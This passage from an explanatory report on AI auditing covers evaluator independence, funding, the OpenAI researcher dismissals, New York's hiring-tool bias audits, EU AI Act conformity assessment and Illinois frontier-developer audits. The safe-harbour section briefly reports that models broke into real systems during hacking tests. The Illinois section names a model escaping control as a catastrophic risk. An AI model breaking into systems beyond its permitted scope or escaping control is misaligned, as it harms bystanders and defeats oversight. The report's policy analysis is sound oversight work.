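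Gujarat's regulator also had real power, and in the year before the experiment it cut off utilities to almost 10% of plants for at least some time. Most AI audits aren't backed by a regulator with similar power, so more honest reports might not lead to the same change in conduct.

### Enron and Boeing

The simple model treats an audit firm as a single person, which can hide conflicts between the firm's interests and those of its partners. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and the scandal destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, within a year. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million the year before the collapse, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Andersen earned around $9 billion a year worldwide, so if exposure would cost it a year's income, honesty was more profitable for the firm whenever the chance of exposure,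 q, was above 0.6%. But the partners in charge of Enron depended on that one client for much of their standing in the firm, so F was enormous for them, while colleagues around the world would share the loss.

A regulator's authority isn't enough to make a check independent. Boeing employees certified most of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, but they still answered to Boeing's managers. An AI law that let developers' staff certify models for a government institute would create the same problem.

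### Who should pay and choose

Charities now fund much of the independent testing of AI. This lets evaluators work without the companies' money, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls such support unpredictable and too small for the field to grow. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, bring the founding members together.

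A pool prevents any one company from cutting off an evaluator it dislikes. But if the Forum also chose the evaluators, the companies would still control the choice as a group, and they share an interest in mild reports. An outside body would need to choose the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Audit practice already allows this. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that the international assurance standard ISAE 3000 separates the party responsible for the subject of an audit from the party that commissions it, which may be a regulator or another third party.

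Governments can also pay, as Britain does for AISI. A public institute doesn't depend on the companies' fees, but ministers who want AI investment could pressure it. It also needs the companies' cooperation wherever the law doesn't require them to give access.

Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. Until such alternatives exist, they would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor.

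### Supervising the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress still let companies pay their auditors but added safeguards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also requires a committee of the board, not the managers whose work is being audited, to hire the auditor. If someone from the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the audit firm generally has to wait a year before auditing that client again.

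The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the conclusions. The PCAOB can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. Its funding comes mainly from fees on those companies, and the government's securities regulator approves its budget and rules.

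Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In the model, inspections raise q and the threat of losing accreditation raises L. These changes could deter an auditor from being lenient even if Larkfield kept paying it.

They would base accreditation on tiers and specialisms, so a firm qualified to audit hiring tools couldn't automatically assess biological risks. This seems sensible, but AI has no agreed methods for much of what an accreditor would examine. A strict scheme introduced now might require methods that are out of date within a year and shut out the small non-profits that invent better ones, while a loose scheme would accredit weak auditors. Starting with rules about conflicts of interest and record-keeping would avoid most of these problems,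 because those rules don't depend on the state of the science. An Illinois law already sets some independence rules for auditors of frontier developers.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for auditors who join AI companies and for company staff who become auditors. The field is so small that making everyone wait a year would remove a noticeable share of the experts. A narrower rule would let a former Anthropic employee join METR immediately but bar them from working on any assessment of Anthropic for a year.

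### AEF-1

Evaluators have started to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard defines conditions for credible third-party evaluations. The Forum cites Transluce's mental-health tests, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and SecureBio's principles as early examples of the standard's adoption.

A shared standard helps evaluators mainly when they negotiate. If one small evaluator insists on editorial control, Larkfield can hire a more obliging competitor, but if every respected evaluator does, Larkfield has to accept or explain why nobody credible will do the work. Readers can also compare a report's terms with the standard. But AEF-1 is voluntary and has no counterpart to the PCAOB's inspectors, so it does little to raise q. The Forum says that far more work is necessary, and wants conditions like these to be codified and enforced.

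### Dependence without money

F is still above zero for an evaluator that refuses the companies' money, as METR says it does. For such an evaluator, F is the value of continued access to their models. It needs the developers' permission to study the most capable models, and if it loses access, it has much less to publish and less to show its donors.

This form of dependence may be harder to spot than a fee because it doesn't appear in any accounts. Evaluators can make it visible by publishing their terms of access and reporting when a company ends or narrows that access. Companies can reduce it by promising access for a fixed period that they can't cut short over an unwelcome finding. A legal right of access would reduce it much further.

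People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had careers typical of the field. According to their open letter about the dismissal, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at AISI, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. AISI and Apollo Research both evaluate OpenAI's models.

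An evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI, probably at a much higher salary, has a personal reason to be agreeable. As at Andersen, the organisation can be financially independent even when the individual isn't. But someone who used to work at an AI company knows where it keeps its records and which answers sound wrong. Banning evaluation organisations from hiring former employees of these companies would make them more independent but less able to find problems.

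### The effective altruism criticism

Shared beliefs are harder to regulate than employment ties. Many people who work on AI safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats catastrophic risk from AI as one of its priorities. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to the movement and to the companies they would oversee. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies.

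Her main example is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. She also mentions someone who had just left Anthropic to join METR. METR replied that it doesn't take money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to judging what models can do.

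METR's reply covers money and timing but not shared beliefs, which could bias an evaluator in either direction. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while people with friends at Anthropic may trust its staff too easily. METR's reviews don't fit either pattern neatly, because METR has accepted that risks were low while criticising Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion.

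I worry more about which questions evaluators choose to ask. A field full of people who fear losing control of AI will study that risk thoroughly and may neglect discrimination or fraud, and no single report would reveal the gap. Companies and funders can fix this by using evaluators with different backgrounds and letting them disagree in public, but cooling-off periods can't fix it.

Disclosure and recusal work reasonably well for family ties in other professions. Evaluators could publish a list of relevant relationships with each report, including any job or board seat under discussion, so that readers don't have to rely on journalists to uncover them.

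### Would large consultancies be more independent?

Big consulting and contracting firms have few ties to effective altruism, and no single AI company provides much of their income. They also have staff, security clearances and experience with auditing rules. Curi gives the example of Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure, for instance, how often models create software vulnerabilities. His criticism is reasonable, but his firm sells a competing service.

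The main weakness of consultancies as auditors is the one Enron exposed, because they can earn far more by helping businesses adopt AI than by auditing the company that makes it. Accenture, which is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, announced a partnership with the company in December 2025 to bring Claude models to large businesses. An evaluator with that much other business would struggle to meet the first condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Readers of Accenture's findings should know about the partnership, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

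According to Curi, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals would be motivated to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and to copy whatever they saw. Few companies would give a competitor access to their weights.

### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Researchers who work without a company's permission don't depend on its goodwill for access, but they face legal risks. Suppose a university researcher sends 2,000 invented CVs to Larkfield's hiring tool to test it for bias. Larkfield's terms of use might forbid fake applications and automated queries. The company could close her account or sue her, and defending against even a weak lawsuit could cost more than her research budget.

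A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from such consequences if they meet certain conditions. A legislature can create one, or a company can promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith. In the example, the conditions might be that the researcher keeps no real applicants' data, doesn't overload the system and gives Larkfield time to fix serious faults before she publishes.

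Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbours for safety research and auditing, which would apply only if auditors follow established best practices. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone suffers harm and nobody has to pay. Such a gap could easily arise, because models have already broken into real systems during hacking tests run on an outside evaluator's infrastructure. If a safe harbour covered every honest mistake, the owners of those systems might have no claim against a careless evaluator. It makes more sense to protect evaluators from retaliation by the company they study while leaving them responsible for damage to bystanders.

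The AI Evaluator Forum asks for similar protection for embedded evaluators, including against retaliatory lawsuits. A company can also retaliate against an evaluator's sources, who are often the company's employees.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation.

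In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The company described a pattern of misconduct.

The researchers replied in their open letter a week later. Each had a different story:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a separate post.
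- **Balesni** said that OpenAI had objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.
- **Wang** said the reason she was given concerned an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

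All three denied leaking information about a new model to the press. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

OpenAI answered on 9 October, saying it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid 'suspicious' exit claims*, 2026). The company said that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and gave no specific reasons.

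Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing more secrets or breaching its former employees' privacy, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. The two sides disagree mainly about the rules. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing the policies for the investigation as the work went on. Dated copies of those policies would help settle this without revealing what anyone shared.

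The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It didn't, although its November agreements gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised. The researchers' other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check and matters even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. METR found an important error in 2025 by asking Anthropic a follow-up question, but an engineer who isn't sure which answers could get him fired will probably say less, and the evaluators won't know what they have missed.

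Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Before an investigation starts, a company could name the staff who may talk to the evaluators and list the subjects that need approval. It could also keep a shared record of what it hands over. If it later wanted to dismiss one of those staff over contact with an evaluator, a board committee could review the evidence first. The company could still punish real leaks, and staff would know in advance what counted as a leak.

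## Required checks of high-risk systems: hiring tools in New York and the EU AI Act

Frontier developers mostly choose whether to allow outside evaluation. Employers in New York City that use automated hiring tools must have them audited under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. The law is the fullest test so far of a compulsory AI audit. The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, but it lets most providers assess their own, and those duties don't begin until December 2027.

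### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

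DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. The law applies to tools that use machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. But it applies only if the employer does one of three things with that output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's decision

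The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The vendor or the employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the rule sets no cooling-off period, so an auditor could take a job with either as soon as the audit ends.

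Employers must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. They must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the rule doesn't require employers to offer one.

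This is much narrower than a governance audit. The auditor has to calculate a few rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the rule specifies little else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rule leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The impact ratio

The main number in a New York audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 400 women and 450 men apply for jobs through Larkfield's tool, and it selects 100 of the women and 150 of the men for interview.

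Women: 100 / 400 = 0.25

Men: 150 / 450 = 0.333

Impact ratio for women: 0.25 / 0.333 = 0.75

Auditors repeat the calculation for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations, such as Hispanic women.

US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, according to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Larkfield's tool would have had to select seven more women to reach that threshold.

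The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. Under the same federal guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if there are few applicants. With 850 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Larkfield's less than 1% of the time. If the tool had selected 10 of 40 women and 15 of 45 men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time.

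New York didn't adopt four-fifths or any other ratio as a pass mark. One example in DCWP's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", for which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The rule presents the audit as properly conducted and doesn't require the employer to stop using the tool. Mondaq's *NYC releases FAQ on city's AEDT law* confirms that employers don't have to act on a bad result, although DCWP will refer claims of discrimination to the city's human rights commission. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so publishing a ratio of 0.33 may give evidence to someone who wants to sue the employer.

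The federal government may soon rescind its guidelines. In 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the planned effective date. Rescinding them wouldn't change New York's calculation, which the city's own rule defines. It also wouldn't end federal liability for practices that disproportionately exclude a group without good reason. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that Congress wrote that liability into law in 1991. But employers would lose the official source of the 0.8 benchmark, which is the only standard most readers have for judging a New York audit.

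### What a good ratio can hide

An impact ratio doesn't measure how well a tool chooses workers. If Larkfield replaced its model with a coin toss, every group's ratio would be close to 1. Federal guidelines ask employers to show that a selection method with an adverse impact is valid, for example because its scores predict job performance, but New York's auditors don't have to check validity.

The audits don't have to cover disability or age either. A tool that scores recorded interviews could mark down everyone with a speech impairment and still get excellent ratios for sex and race. Disability would be harder to audit this way, because many applicants don't disclose it and the category covers very different conditions. But readers may not realise that a "bias audit" leaves it out.

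Results for small groups are unreliable. In another example in DCWP's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and publish the group's numbers. This avoids misleading ratios but gives people in the smallest groups less information about how the tool treats them.

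The rule also lets auditors combine data from several employers, and doesn't require separate results for each kind of job. Larkfield's tool, which ranks women lower for warehouse jobs, could get a perfect score this way:

| Jobs | Women selected | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Office | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 (men) |
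| All jobs | 100 of 300 (33%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths test for both kinds of job, favoring women in one and men in the other, but the published summary would show no difference between women and men.

A similar problem affects tools that score people instead of selecting them. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which is a poor measure when employers use the tool to pick a few top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, women's chance of an interview is one-ninth of men's.

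Missing data can distort any of these figures. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but they don't have to estimate how leaving them out affected the results. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's main difficulties. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that collected audits published under the law and built software to carry out such audits.

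The ratio is still useful because it costs little to calculate, anyone can check the arithmetic, and a ratio of 0.5 based on thousands of applicants is a good reason to ask questions. Employers could make it much more informative by publishing it for each type of job and at the cut-off they actually use.

### How many employers posted an audit

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the first six months after the law took effect. In the best-known compliance study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

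About 95% of the 391 employers posted no audit, but the study can't show how many of them broke the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to post. If only one in ten of the 391 used such a tool, almost half of those users posted an audit. If half of the 391 used one, about 9% of users did. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

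Nearly all the audits they found had impact ratios above 0.8. This might mean that most hiring tools treat groups fairly equally, but employers with bad results might also have stopped using the tool, or decided the law didn't apply to them and posted nothing. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how biased hiring tools are in general.

### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an assessment of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the enforcement system was ineffective.

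DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that someone told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. (They work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

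Even a perfect helpline wouldn't have brought in many complaints. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software ranked her, and an employer that ignores the law won't have sent the notice that would tell her. Complaints work better for problems people can see, such as being overcharged at a shop.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. These violations were unproven, and one company may have had several, but the difference is too large to be explained by borderline cases. DCWP hadn't followed its own formal review procedure or asked the city's technology office for help, although it had an arrangement to do so.

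The sample of 32 companies was also poorly suited to finding offenders. DCWP drew it from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. All of the companies had at least tried to comply, so the review couldn't have found an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it had limited resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Its point about resources is reasonable, but the lack of evidence doesn't mean much because DCWP had hardly looked for non-compliance.

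Weak enforcement can make it cheaper for employers to skip the audit. A single violation that lasts a year would cost about $550,000 at the maximum rate (365 × $1,500). If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cares only about money will skip it unless the chance of being caught is above about 3.6%. Some employers will comply anyway because they respect the law or fear bad publicity, but they are probably not the ones that most need an audit.

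### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The biggest weakness is the definition of a covered tool. An employer decides for itself whether it gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, and doesn't have to tell the city or explain its reasoning.

Employers can easily avoid the test, even without meaning to. For example, one of Larkfield's customers might add the tool's score out of 100 to a recruiter's score out of 100 and interview the applicants with the highest totals. The law doesn't seem to apply, because the tool has no more weight than the recruiter. But if the recruiter gives almost everyone between 70 and 80 while the tool's scores run from 10 to 90, the tool decides nearly every case, because its scores can differ by 80 points and the recruiter's rarely differ by more than 10.

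An employer could also say that a person makes the final decision. The ICO's conversations with British employers suggested that this may be true only on paper, and nobody could tell from an employer's website whether a person really decides.

A better law would use a simpler test, such as whether the tool scores or ranks applicants at all. That would cover some tools that have little effect on hiring decisions, and more employers would have to pay for audits. A cheaper fix would be to require every employer that uses such a tool but considers itself exempt to say so publicly and give its reason. DCWP could then check a sample of those reasons, and an employer that used such a tool but published neither an audit nor a reason would be violating the law.

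### What the city has done since

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical help and closer reviews of audits, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up ways to find violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than most of the promises, because people will rarely complain about an employer that posts nothing.

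Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. DCWP could use its new analysts to search for employers that buy such tools but post no audit, which would go further than its reply to the Comptroller.

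The New York City Council's latest law on the subject, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. It doesn't close the gap in the definition or change what private employers have to do.

Newer laws in Connecticut and Illinois don't require audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the Connecticut law, effective in October 2027, which draws on Local Law 144 but requires notices instead. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing in discrimination suits. Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. This gives Illinois employers a reason to test their tools, whereas New York employers can comply with Local Law 144 however poor their audit results are. However, applicants in Illinois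 don't get to see the test results.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats high-risk systems much as the EU treats lifts or toys. Before selling one, the *provider*, meaning the company that develops it or puts its name on it, must show that it meets a list of legal requirements. This process is called *conformity assessment*. The requirements cover risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. (The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.)

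A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates. The Act's list of uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Who does the assessment depends on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
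| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems where such standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, usually a notified body |

A *notified body* is an independent organisation, often a commercial certification firm, that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments. For biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor carries out the assessment instead.

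Larkfield could therefore sell its hiring tool in Europe without any outsider examining it first. The company would check its own quality management system, compare its technical file with the Act's requirements and confirm that it had developed the tool as the file describes. Then it would sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and register it in an EU database. In ISO/IEC's terms, all of this is a first-party check.

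A provider can avoid the EU's checks if it concludes that its system, although on the high-risk list, poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. As in New York, the company makes this judgement itself, but the EU also requires it to write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and show them to the authorities on request. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks applicants by analysing their personal histories couldn't use it.

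### The technical file and later changes

The technical file is the main evidence in both kinds of assessment. It has to describe:

- what the system is for, how it works and who should oversee it
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- how the provider tested the system, with the measures it used, signed and dated test reports, and any potentially discriminatory effects
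- the known risks, what the provider did about them and how it will monitor the system after sale
- the standards it applied and the changes it has made

The provider must keep the file for ten years. The file covers far more than a New York auditor has to examine, including disability and validity, at least indirectly, through the requirements on accuracy and on risks to people's rights. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups, so like Local Law 144 it has no numerical pass mark. The public doesn't see the file. The database will contain basic facts about each system, such as its purpose and provider, but applicants in the EU won't be able to look up the selection rate for women, as applicants in New York sometimes can.

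A notified body reads the same file and can also examine the training and test data, ask for further tests and run its own. If nothing else is enough to settle whether the system complies, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. This gives it a legal route to white-box access, whereas frontier evaluators have to negotiate for it. Certificates last up to four years for listed uses and up to five for products, and the notified body audits the provider's quality system in the meantime.

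A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or that changes its purpose. If Larkfield's file includes a plan to retrain the tool every month and limits on how far the tool's behaviour may shift, retraining within those limits doesn't count. Replacing the underlying model probably would, unless Larkfield had planned for that too.

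This is a sensible response to audits going out of date, and better than New York's rule, which lets an employer update a tool the day after its audit and wait a year for the next one. It still depends on the provider to recognise a substantial modification and admit to it. A broad enough plan could also allow almost any change in advance, so authorities will need to read the plans carefully.

### The new dates

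The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, including hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amended Act postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, days before the first of the old deadlines. Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

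Lawmakers postponed the rules so that the necessary standards and support would be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to define what that means in practice. The European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft standard on quality management went out for public comment only in October 2025.

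A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, which the Commission has officially recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption. Without harmonised standards, Larkfield could still assess its own hiring tool, but it would have to interpret the law itself, and an authority would find it harder to prove that interpretation wrong. A provider of face recognition would instead have to go to a notified body.

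That could be a problem, because EU countries have also been slow to prepare for notified bodies. Several missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that approve these bodies. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. If they are late, more biometric providers would need notified bodies just when there might be too few of them.

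### Should providers assess themselves?

The best argument for self-assessment is the shortage of qualified assessors. The AI Act's preamble says that outside assessment should be limited, at least at first, because certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the risks of systems such as hiring tools. The EU has already had a shortage of certifiers for medical devices. After stricter rules took effect in 2021, manufacturers waited so long for notified bodies that lawmakers had to extend the deadlines in 2023. Similar waits for AI could keep useful products off the market and delay fixes to faulty ones.

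Providers also know their systems best and update them often. Even when providers assess themselves, authorities can demand the technical file, examine the training data and take a system off the market. A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

One argument against letting Larkfield assess itself is that it has a conflict of interest, since it would lose sales if it decided that its results weren't good enough. It might also miss its own mistakes even if it tried to find them. For example, the British providers that checked for bias by guessing candidates' gender and ethnicity could have put those checks in a technical file in good faith. The amended AI Act may help with this problem because, according to Orrick, it widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect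 bias.

I doubt that a notified body would solve these problems, though critics of self-assessment sometimes assume it would. Providers choose and pay notified bodies, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who underreported their pollution. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality system. PIP knew about inspections in advance and hid the silicone before they took place. New York requires outside auditors, and the Comptroller's list of potential violations there included problems with the auditors' independence.

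Combining the two systems would make sense for hiring tools. Providers could keep assessing most of the requirements themselves, while an independent auditor measured and published selection rates for each type of job. This would need far fewer experts than full certification. The Commission can also extend compulsory outside assessment to more of the listed uses once there are enough notified bodies to do it.

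Random inspections would help under any of these arrangements. If a provider could save €100,000 by doing less work on its file than the Act requires, and authorities inspected one file in 20, a fine of more than €2 million would make the expected penalty larger than the saving. The Act allows much larger fines for all but small companies. But inspections deter cheating only if the inspectors can recognise a bad file, and DCWP found one problem in a set of audits where the Comptroller found 17.

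## Legal audit duties for developers of the most capable models

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. California and New York require the same companies to disclose their safety practices but not to hire an auditor. The European Union expects outside experts to test the most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test them itself.

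### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

The audit duty applies to *large frontier developers*. These are companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small lab owned by a large company could qualify.

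From 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year and have a *frontier AI framework*, a published set of rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The audit does not cover bias in a hiring tool, however severe.

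The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the company to:

- write, publish and follow its framework, review it every year, and justify any material change publicly within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months
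- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework

The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. A company could therefore report an incident a month late and still pass the audit, unless its framework also promised prompt reporting.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the act sets no cooling-off period or limit on how long an auditor can work for the same company. The act also doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers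 only ownership, an auditor could also sell the company consulting services. It's unclear, for example, whether Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic would count as a financial interest.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. The act doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing models, so auditors may have to argue for both. The company can make auditors work on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to show later how they reached a conclusion.

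The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real power. At Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, this assessment should reveal that the head of sales can overrule the safety committee. The report also lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

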